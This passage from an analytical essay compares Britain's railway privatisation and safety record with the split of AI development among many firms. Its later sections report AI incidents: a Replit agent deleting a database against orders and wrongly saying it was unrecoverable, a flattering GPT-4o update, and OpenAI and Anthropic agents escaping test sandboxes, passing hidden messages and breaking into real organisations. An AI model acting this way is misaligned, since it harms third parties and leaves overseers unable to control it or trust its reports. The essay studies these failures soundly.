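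Of the three countries with suitable records, only Britain separated track from trains. Australia and much of the European Union also did so, but comparable Australian data started in 2001 and the EU's in 2004, too late for a before-and-after study. Evans later found that fatal train collisions and derailments in the EU fell by 6.3% a year between 1990 and 2009. That is mildly reassuring, but the figure combines countries that reorganised their railways in different ways and at different times.

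### More inspectors

The British government strengthened safety regulation while it was breaking up the railway. The Railway Inspectorate had 31 staff at the end of 1988, just after the Clapham accident. It had 71 in March 1994, just before the break-up, 108 in March 2000 and about 200 in 2006, when the new accident investigation branch employed another 45. Evans thinks most of this growth resulted from the restructuring, though some would have happened anyway because the public had become more concerned about rail safety. There were more companies to supervise, they came and went more often, and they produced far more documents for inspectors to read. Savage noticed the same need for extra supervision after deregulation in American trucking, aviation and railways.

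Evans's figures therefore cover a divided railway with much stronger regulation. They can't show how safe a divided railway would have been with 31 inspectors. They also don't show that the inspectors made the difference, since most of the increase in their number came after Ladbroke Grove, and the Inspectorate had achieved little at Paddington with the staff it had.

### How TPWS ended a run of fatal crashes

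The effect of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) is much easier to see. Where a signal has TPWS, transmitters between the rails switch on when it turns red. If a train passes over them, equipment on the train applies the emergency brakes. A second pair of transmitters, some distance before the signal, works as a speed trap. The first of the pair starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the brakes come on because it is going too fast to stop. Unlike with AWS, the driver can't cancel the braking. Train companies and Railtrack had to finish installing TPWS by the end of 2003.

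*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal train accident since 1967 and separates out those in which a train passed a red signal and collided with another on a conflicting route, as at Ladbroke Grove. There were 15 of these from 1967 to 2001, two or three in each five-year period. British Rail made almost every other kind of fatal train accident rarer during those years, but not this kind, and privatisation had no visible effect on its frequency. From 2002 to 2019 there were none. If the old rate had continued, the chance of 18 years without one would have been less than one in two thousand.

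Evans counted 26 fatal accidents involving signals passed at danger (SPADs) in the EU, Norway and Switzerland from 2000 to 2010. None were in Britain, which ran about an eighth of the EU's trains.

TPWS isn't effective above 75 mph, according to Railnews (2026), and the industry plans to replace it with the European Train Control System, which it is now fitting on the southern end of the East Coast Main Line. TPWS can also fail. At Greenford in west London, a passenger train passed two red signals and ran about a mile, on to a single track that a freight train still occupied (RAIB, 2014). The train and both signals had TPWS, but it did not apply the brakes. No one was hurt, so the incident does not appear in Evans's tables.

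### The record to 2026

By the end of 2019, Britain had gone twelve calendar years without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun. The last was Grayrigg, in February 2007. With the extra years included, Evans estimated that the accident rate had fallen by 7.4% a year over the long run, faster than his earlier estimate. He put the average for 2019 at 0.17 fatal accidents a year, or about one every six years.

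Extending British Rail's 5% trend in the same way, and allowing for traffic growth, gives about seven fatal train accidents for 2004 to 2013, compared with the one that occurred. Projections become less reliable the further they extend, and a unified railway would probably have adopted TPWS and newer trains too. Still, whatever the division did to safety knowledge, it did not stop train travel from becoming much safer.

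Three fatal accidents have happened since, the first at Carmont in August 2020. In October 2024 a train near Talerddig in Wales slid out of the passing loop where it should have stopped and collided head-on with another at about 30 mph, and a passenger died. On 19 June 2026 a train from Corby to London ran into the back of a stationary one near Elstow, south of Bedford. The driver, Shaun Burton, died, and more than 160 of the roughly 257 people on the two trains were injured.

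If the rate had stayed at Evans's 2019 estimate, the chance of three or more fatal accidents by the end of 2026 would have been about one in eight. If it had kept falling by 7.4% a year, the chance would have been about one in sixteen. The rate is worth watching, but these odds are not good evidence that the long improvement has reversed.

Elstow also appears to be the first fatal crash since Ladbroke Grove in which a train passed a red signal. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026) reported the investigators' first findings that the train in front had stopped because a fault in its AWS had applied the brakes. The signal behind it was correctly red. The Corby train passed that signal at about 58 mph while still accelerating, reached about 76 mph, and hit the other train at around 50 mph, according to Black Cat Radio's later report, *RAIB issues interim report into the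 train crash near Elstow* (2026). Investigators have not yet explained why the Corby train passed the signal.

Dave Calfe, leader of the train drivers' union Aslef, said that TPWS had not been installed there and would have prevented the crash, according to the Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train*. (The 76 mph in the headline is Burton's speed when he braked, not when he passed the signal.) This is a union's claim, not a finding, but it is plausible. The regulations required TPWS mainly at signals that protect junctions, and this collision was between two trains going the same way on the same track, a type that had last killed anyone in the 1980s. The train also travelled far enough past the signal to gain 18 mph, so automatic braking at the signal would have had a good chance of stopping it in time.

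The recent record on other risks is mixed. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) says that the railway has become safer by virtually every significant measure in twenty years, but that RAIB had a relatively high number of fatal accidents to investigate in 2025, several of them at level crossings. Hines also reports rising deaths at level crossings, and a track worker died at Radlett in March 2026 (ORR, 2026).

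### What accident counts miss

Accidents depend on more than an industry's safety knowledge. TPWS stops a train whether or not anyone has worked out why drivers keep missing the signal, so it can reduce deaths while understanding stays the same or gets worse. Knowledge also takes time to disappear. The engineers who maintained the track in 1995 had mostly learned their work at British Rail, so if the new companies were failing to train successors, the accident figures might not have shown it for ten or twenty years.

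Accident figures would never show some losses of safety knowledge. Before privatisation, the Railway Inspectorate published about eight accident reports a year. Afterwards the industry's own formal inquiries largely took over, and the companies generally did not publish the results. This lasted until the Rail Accident Investigation Branch started work in 2005. For about a decade, engineers had less chance of reading about other companies' mistakes, even though fatal train accidents were becoming rarer.

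Near misses are far more common than crashes, but counts of them may mislead. Elvik warned that a high number of reported incidents may be a sign that people care about safety rather than a sign of danger, and Evans left incident data out of his analysis partly for that reason. A better measure might be how often accidents and near misses repeat ones that investigators have already explained. No one appears to have compiled such figures for British Rail and its successors.

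Overspeeding at junctions is an example of what that measure might pick up. In 2022 a train almost overturned at Spital Junction, near Peterborough. The signal had changed to green as the train approached, and an indicator showed that the train would turn off the main line, but the driver accelerated as if the route were straight ahead. RAIB investigated, and in 2023 almost the same thing happened at the same junction. Both trains took the turn at two to three times the permitted speed. Similar incidents followed at Manor Park in 2024, at Grantham twice in 2025, and at Cambridge Junction in Hertfordshire in December 2025. ORR called an urgent meeting of the industry that month.

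None of these six incidents killed anyone, so they do not appear in a count of fatal accidents. Andrew Hall, RAIB's chief inspector, wrote in his last annual review that the industry "cannot just hope" that outcomes will always be so benign.

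## How AI came to be built by many firms, 2020 to 2026

Parliament deliberately divided British Rail with a single Act that took about three years to carry out. Nobody made such a decision about AI, but firms divided the work among themselves, one contract at a time, because renting part of an AI product cost far less than making all of it.

### From one team to a chain of suppliers

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces the division of AI work back about two decades. In early machine learning, one organisation, often one researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. Then researchers published labelled datasets, such as the ImageNet collection of pictures, and companies began paying crowds of online workers to label more data. Researchers also learned to fine-tune existing models, training them a little further for a new task, so a team no longer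 had to start from nothing.

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers and receives the model's reply, but the customer never gets a copy of the model. Other firms soon built products on it, such as tools for writing advertising copy. Some cloud companies already sold other kinds of AI this way. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for sale to universities. A student with a complaint about it might have had to deal with the university, the software's maker and Amazon.

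Other providers released open weights, meaning they published the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it. Meta did this in July 2023 with Llama 2, which most businesses could use free of charge. A provider that publishes weights can no longer see how people use the model or withdraw a faulty version, as it could if it sold access only through an API. However, changes made through an API can reach every customer at once, including those whose products depended on the old behaviour.

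Cloud companies also began renting out other providers' models alongside their own. A product can therefore be several steps away from the firm that trained its model. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese company ByteDance accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and that IBM rents them when a client's application needs a larger model.

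Firms divided the work further as they built agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using other software, so it needs connections to systems such as order records and payments. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. One firm can now write a connector for an agent that a second firm builds on a third firm's model. Business software companies also sell platforms for building and running agents.

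### A shoe shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shoe shop wants an agent to answer its customers and issue refunds. A model provider has trained the language model, and a cloud platform hosts it. An application developer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shoppers don't see. The developer also adds safety filters and connects the agent to the shop's order records and a payment company. The shop sets the refund policy, and a shopper types a complaint about a pair of boots.

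The table shows what each of them can usually see. Contracts vary, so some entries will be wrong for some products.

| Who | Training data | Test results | Usage logs | Local harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sees the data it chose for the model | Sees its own tests of the model, but not the developer's tests of the agent | Sees traffic on its own servers if the contract allows, but usually not traffic on another firm's cloud | Sees almost none unless someone reports them |
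| Platform | Sees none for other firms' models | Sees what the provider publishes and any tests of its own | Sees the volume of traffic, and its content if the contract allows | Sees almost none |
| Application developer | Sees none, apart from data it adds itself | Sees what the provider publishes and its own tests of the agent | Sees its agent's conversations and actions | Sees complaints that the shop passes on |
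| Shop | Sees none | Sees what the developer chooses to show | Sees transcripts, if the developer supplies them | Sees wrong refunds and angry customers |
| Shopper | Sees none | Sees none | Sees one conversation | Sees the harm, but perhaps not that an AI caused it |

Suppose a new version of the model is slightly more likely to believe a shopper who claims that a manager has already approved the refund. The provider's tests might show a small rise in agreeableness. The developer might notice that refunds have gone up for a few of its clients, and the shop might blame its losses on fraud. Each has some of the hazard information, but none has a strong reason to ask the others for the rest.

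*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded legal study, explains why a business like the shop may not know about a risk that its suppliers have created. The suppliers may keep it secret for commercial reasons, or may not know about it either. The risk may also come from how the suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when the business starts using the product. A duty to disclose would help with commercial secrecy, but suppliers can't disclose a risk they haven't noticed.

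Some of these limits on what each firm can see are desirable. Shoppers would not want staff at three other companies to read their messages, and the shop may have chosen a contract that prevents it.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see in such a chain. A firm generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or where its data goes.

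They argue that this makes risk assessment difficult, and sometimes impossible. Assessing the refund agent requires knowing both how the provider trained and tested the model and how the shop uses it. They conclude that in many cases no firm knows enough about both. Firms further down the chain may not learn of a fault until the product behaves oddly, and may then struggle to find its source.

Providers partly create the horizon themselves. Customers may depend heavily on a large provider that depends very little on any one of them, so the provider can offer a standard contract that disclaims responsibility for what happens and lets it change or withdraw the service. Cobbe and colleagues suggest checks on who customers are and what they want the service for, like those that banks make, but acknowledge that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain.

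Their paper argues from legal and technical sources, and they did not measure how far any firm can see. Common ownership doesn't guarantee a clear view either. British Rail's Clifford Hale misread his own department's signalling figures before Clapham. But he could have ordered someone to check what lay behind them, whereas the shoe shop can't give orders to a model provider.

According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a language model's supply chain can add its own system prompt to the same conversation, but can see only the one it added. A developer whose agent ignores an instruction may be unable to tell whether another firm's hidden instruction overrode it.

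### Whose job is it?

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always placed the responsibility with someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

One engineer compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment for a customer who then uses the pipe for gun barrels. Another had built a machine translation demonstration from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework, because he hadn't built it, and he thought the client who deployed the finished service should deal with any bias in the translations. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual reality products for defence companies was glad that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between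 engineers and users. He also distrusted Facebook, which owned the platform his product ran on, and said his firm was building on sand.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that nobody has to understand how every part works. Large programs would be almost impossible without it, but they argue that engineers also learn from it to treat the people their software affects as somebody else's responsibility.

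Some interviewees did act. One engineer's team had to build a system to track garment workers' movements. She had looked through the client's videos, which she may have been the only one to examine, and seen people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She worried that the system would count their short rests as idleness. Her team gave the job a low priority until the client left.

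These interviews can't show how common such attitudes are. Widder and Nafus found some of the participants through existing contacts, and 26 of the 27 were men. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer firms were building on other firms' models.

Several of the gaps the engineers described were inside one company. A researcher who spoke to customers said that filling in the ethics assessment was not his role, although he thought he might do it better than the engineers who did. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for AI, includes gaps between teams or levels of one organisation as well as gaps between firms in a supply chain. The garment project suggests that people take responsibility for what they have seen for themselves. Separate ownership makes that harder, but a large company can also keep its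 engineers away from its customers.

### Faults between the parts

In the most mathematical of these studies, Hopkins and colleagues represent an AI supply chain as a graph. Each model or dataset is a point, with arrows to whatever someone builds from it. This lets them define mathematically problems that the other researchers describe in words.

One problem is hidden interactions between different firms' work. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a hospital's data without knowing that the provider had already trained it on some of the same records, the model may be overconfident about similar cases, and the developer has no reason to check. Another problem is dispersed control, where a supplier changes its model and the developer cannot restore the old behaviour by changing its own part.

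They also tested how well information survives as it passes along the chain. An employer uses a hiring tool made from several firms' models and must explain why it rejected an applicant. The explanation estimates how much a small change in each input, such as years of experience, would have changed the score. The employer can probe only its own model, so it combines its estimate with one from its supplier, which has done the same with its own supplier. Each estimate contains a small error.

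For a chain of d models, they prove that

E₁ ≤ C₃^(d−1) × E_d + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

Here E₁ is the expected squared error in the employer's explanation, and E_d is the error in the explanation from the firm at the start of the chain. The constants C₃ and C₄ depend on how noisy the estimates are and how sharply the models respond to changes in their inputs. If C₃ is 2 and there are four models, the upper limit on the final error includes eight times the original error, plus the errors added along the way. If C₃ is below 1, early errors shrink along the chain.

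In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the combined explanations moved further from the truth as chains grew longer and wider. A rejected applicant who followed a combined explanation would have had to change more to get accepted than one who followed an explanation from a firm that could probe the whole system.

This is one of the few studies to compare a divided system with the same system under one owner, and the divided one did worse. But it concerns numerical explanations, which can pick up arithmetic errors as they pass between firms. A warning that shoppers can talk the model into refunds is more likely to be lost because nobody sends it. Hopkins and colleagues also suppose, without testing it, that when one organisation controls all the parts, its teams can solve such problems internally. British Rail's record before Clapham is a reason to doubt that.

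Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most safety tests examine either a model on its own or a finished application from the outside, and so miss what happens between the application's components. In their example, an employee tells a company's wellbeing chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's service classifies all of this as a mental health crisis. The company's server then receives a crisis plan, a model writes a grave reply, and the employee, who was only briefly stressed, has a formal report on his file.

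An audit of the chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not its cause, and a test of the language model alone would reveal nothing wrong. Something similar happened before the Hatfield crash, when rails cracked although track and trains both met the standards. The chatbot example is invented, however, and Neumann and Singh don't estimate how often such failures happen.

They also doubt that open weights solve the problem, because an auditor who can inspect the model still can't see the prompts and filters that other firms have put around it. Agents make auditing even harder because they may choose their tools while they work. The chain of firms behind a shopper's refund may not exist until she asks for it, and may be different the next time. No one can inspect that chain in advance, so anyone investigating a failure would depend on whatever records each firm kept.

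### Warnings that anyone could read

Firms also ignore hazard information that is public. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, displays security scan results. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took a list of 16,977 models on the site that one scanning database had flagged as unsafe, for instance because loading the model could run hidden code. They then searched public software projects for the models' names.

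They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in at least one project. The models' names appeared in over 21,000 places in the code of more than 5,000 projects. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones and used them in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects.

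Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in how the code used these models. None of the patterns they found included a check on where a model came from or a step to make it safe. Some developers had switched off protections the software offered.

These counts measure exposure rather than harm. A scanner can raise a false alarm, a model's name in the code doesn't prove that anyone runs it, and some developers may have written their code before the warning appeared. The counts also couldn't include private companies' code, where most of the money is.

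The study is still useful because the warning is on a public website, so the accountability horizon can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had the job of checking that users of a flagged model had read the warning and acted on it. Cullen found the same gap in the railway's handling of recommendations, and the industry closed it by making the regulator follow each one up.

### Many products, few models

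The industry has many parts, but a few firms are behind a large share of them. Cen and colleagues tried to map the whole network. They searched month by month for news about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract every relationship mentioned in more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. After removing rarely mentioned names, they had 4,520 organisations. They tried to check 50 of the relationships by hand and found 45 entirely right and one partly wrong. They could not verify the other four.

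Counting only established ties between companies, they measured how unevenly the ties were spread.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equally connected companies that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The last column is the inverse of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The ties concerning models are spread among 1,204 companies, but they are as concentrated as if 28 companies held equal shares of them. The organisations with the most ties as suppliers or buyers were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia and Anthropic.

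The method exaggerates this concentration somewhat. Cen and colleagues searched for the 36 providers by name, so those firms were bound to have many of the ties. They also counted every tie equally, whether it was worth a thousand dollars or a billion. They think weighting firms by revenue would probably show even more concentration, which is plausible.

They also report that concentration is rising, with the top 10% of companies holding a growing share of the ties since late 2023. But the number of equally connected companies that would give the same concentration has also risen, which would suggest that concentration is falling. Probably the gap between the best-connected firms and the smallest ones is widening while the number of well-connected firms grows.

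Concentration could make it easier to learn from incidents. A provider whose model runs in thousands of customer service agents could notice the same refund trick in dozens of shops, each of which would see only an isolated fraud. It could then correct the model for all the shops that reach it through the provider's own servers. But a fault in one model can reach thousands of products before anyone notices. A firm in a central position may also fail to use what it knows, as Railtrack did with signal SN109. Railtrack had the signal's full record, while each train operator saw only its own drivers' mistakes.

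### No British Rail to start from

British Rail had a body of safety knowledge to lose when the government broke it up, but AI never had an equivalent. Hopkins and colleagues describe early builders who each worked alone. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025), the supply chains that replaced them grew with "little shared planning or centralized design".

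In 2020 hardly anyone knew how an AI customer service agent with access to a payment system might fail, because hardly any existed. Firms are learning this now, when the industry is already split among many of them. So for AI, part of the question is whether shared safety knowledge forms at all, so that a failure at one firm changes what the others do.

Some companies keep most of the chain in-house. Google trains its own models, runs them in its own data centres and puts them into its own search engine and email. The closest thing to a fair test of how splitting the work among firms matters would be to compare how quickly such a company corrects a fault with how quickly several firms correct a similar one in a shared product. None of these researchers has made that comparison with real products.

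## Who learned of the hazard in the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Comparing how quickly firms correct faults requires dated records of who knew about each fault. Few such records existed until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish detailed accounts of their own failures. In November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about one of those failures. These documents are too few for a fair comparison, but they show where particular warnings stopped being passed on.

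Two cases from 2025 were simpler, because the people affected could see the fault and complain. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good, so it went ahead. None of its release tests measured flattery. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

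In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Lemkin described the incident publicly, Replit's chief executive apologised within days, and the company began separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent worked on. Users of other firms' coding agents benefited from that change only if those firms read the news and copied it.

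In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into the systems of uninvolved organisations, some of which did not notice.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training experimental models by giving agents tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, another company's product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found the note, and agents began using the service as an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

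According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team opened an investigation the next day, closed the route it had found, rebuilt the service and told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw.

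Rebuilding Artifactory happened to wipe the message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed or what it meant. They restarted the cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

Over the next few days, agents stuck on a very hard test broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, to look for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. SiliconANGLE reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, writes that Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible when it published a notice on 16 July.

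OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they found out when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July. For several days, Hugging Face had known about an attack but not that it came from models OpenAI was running on its own computers, and OpenAI had not known about the attack.

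Tom's Hardware criticised the ten days between the break-in and OpenAI's admission. The period of more than six weeks before the break-in seems worse, because one team at OpenAI had seen the hazard but the people who later had to deal with it had not heard about it. OpenAI trained these models, ran the tests and operated the sandboxes, so the project was about as unified as AI work gets. Similarly, British Rail had learned at Oxted that wire counts were needed but did not ensure they were done at Waterloo.

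OpenAI's records also contained an earlier warning. When staff reviewed one training run, they found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Staff found this only after improving their monitoring with lessons from the investigation. Network Rail also found it easier to collect data than to spot the hazard in it. Its measuring trains had photographed the missing joints at Grayrigg two days before the crash there.

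OpenAI says it now isolates its sandboxes more strictly, restricts internet access and uses much more computing power to monitor what models write as they reason. It also set aside the model mainly responsible and delayed training of its most advanced models.

### A rival acts on the warning

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted a competitor, Anthropic, to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on Thursday 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by Friday it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. It told the organisations on Monday and published the report on 30 July.

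Anthropic's response to OpenAI's warning is the best evidence in these cases against the idea that a divided industry can't learn. Anthropic acted in two days, although OpenAI is a separate company. British Rail took eighteen months to issue its testing instruction after Oxted, even though its depots were all under the same management. The comparison somewhat favours the AI firms, since Anthropic could check its own files without anyone's cooperation, and OpenAI's warning was widely reported on technology news sites, while the Oxted faults had received no such publicity.

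The intrusions came from a misunderstanding between two companies. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environments, and Anthropic supplied the models and the instructions. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither firm knew that the environments were connected to the internet.

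In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it broke into a company it had found by scanning thousands of addresses, and stopped when it realised the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

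Each firm had evidently assumed something about the other's work, and either could have found the mistake by checking whether the test machines could reach a public website. Anthropic concluded that both firms should have checked the connections and read the records more thoroughly, and wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. That is a good way to handle a problem between two firms, because the repairs don't have to wait until they settle whose fault it was.

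The quick review missed a fourth intrusion, which dated from January 2026 and involved a test by the same partner. Anthropic found it seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts requested by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The intrusion was in a set of runs that Anthropic's search had skipped. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

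Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation in a later assessment. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, since Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. Its researchers reran the package incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when it had unambiguous proof. They concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards excuses for continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

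If the investigation had ended in July, Anthropic would have corrected the network settings and left the model's behaviour unchanged. Cullen had criticised railway companies for similarly stopping at the local fault. The July explanation was also more comfortable for a firm that sells the models, so Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction.

### The Medicare portal

Before any of this became public, another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website, a portal of statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts that the minister responsible for the agency released on 23 November.

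OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a research body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency by email that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

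Three dates in the table come from other reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, gives the dates of the notice to the Signals Directorate and the first request for details. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) gives the date of the prime minister's speech.

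| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent broke into the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in during a review of old test and training runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed the address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public | Still only OpenAI |
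| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email in a daily check | The cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | Staff began testing the claim, and the head of information security alerted other executives | The agency's technology managers |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cybersecurity authorities |
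| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard, along with two national cybersecurity offices | The centre of government |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | |
| By 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the break-in in a speech at the United Nations | The public |

Nearly twelve weeks passed between the break-in and OpenAI's email. For almost eight of those weeks, nobody knew about the break-in. Services Australia evidently had not noticed it. OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done, but reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" only after the Hugging Face incident.

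OpenAI then knew about the flaw for at least four weeks before Services Australia did. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had meant to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Railtrack's engineers likewise collected data on cracked rails before setting a limit. But the flaw stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else could have used it. A short email in mid-August, naming the page and promising details later, would have let the agency begin closing the flaw a month earlier.

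OpenAI was not a supplier to Services Australia, so the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe doesn't really apply. No contract specified whom either side should contact, and the company wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI had other ways to get attention. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the break-in. Altman may have kept quiet, or his staff may not have told him.

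A long delay wasn't inevitable just because the victims were outsiders. Anthropic found its intrusions on a Friday and told the victims it could reach on the Monday, and they weren't its customers either. OpenAI's delay looks more like a choice to learn more before speaking, and a legal deadline could have limited it.

The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from one public agency to the prime minister's office. Some of the delay was reasonable, since staff had to confirm that a stranger's email was true, and they began protecting the portal while they checked. But the delay occurred within a single government, and the released messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

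The breach has affected government more than anything else. Ministers set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach has also strengthened the case for the AI safety law the government plans for 2027. Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by how late the notice came. Hollingworth also reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

### Inside, between and outside

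The table below sorts the failures by where the warning or the check went missing. The classification is an inference from the published accounts.

| Failure | Where it lay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | Inside OpenAI |
| Replit's agent wrongly told a customer that he could not recover his data | Between supplier and customer |
| The people who saw the message board in May did not alert those who led the response in July | Inside OpenAI |
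| OpenAI identified its models five days after Hugging Face announced the attack | Towards an outsider |
| Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked that the tests were sealed off | Between suppliers |
| Records of Claude's break-ins went unread for months | Inside Anthropic, and perhaps Irregular |
| OpenAI waited at least four weeks to tell Services Australia | Towards an outsider |
| News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office | Inside the Australian government |

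Half of the failures on the list were within organisations rather than between them, a lower share than at Southall and Ladbroke Grove but a similar pattern. The internal failures also tended to come first. OpenAI, for example, could not warn Hugging Face about something its own managers had not understood.

Two rows in the table concern people outside the supply chain, and the railway offers no close parallel. Railtrack knew every company whose trains ran on its track, but a firm testing an agent with an unintended internet connection cannot list in advance the organisations it may need to warn. It therefore has to be able to quickly contact organisations it has never dealt with.

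The selection of cases is badly skewed, though. Most of the 2026 cases arose while large laboratories were training or testing their own models, and we know about them because the laboratories looked for problems and published what they found. If a fault began in a shop's refund agent and the shop blamed it on fraud, there would be no such record. The table therefore probably understates failures between suppliers.

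### What the laboratories now publish

OpenAI also began to report smaller incidents. On 16 September it disclosed six and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Nine days later, it disclosed that its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online, and reported dozens of incidents affecting third parties (Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

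The October reports were less reassuring about how quickly incidents come to light. OpenAI rated two of the four new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Publishing late is still much better than not publishing, because other laboratories can learn from an October report about an agent that misbehaved in the spring, but the victims needed to know sooner.

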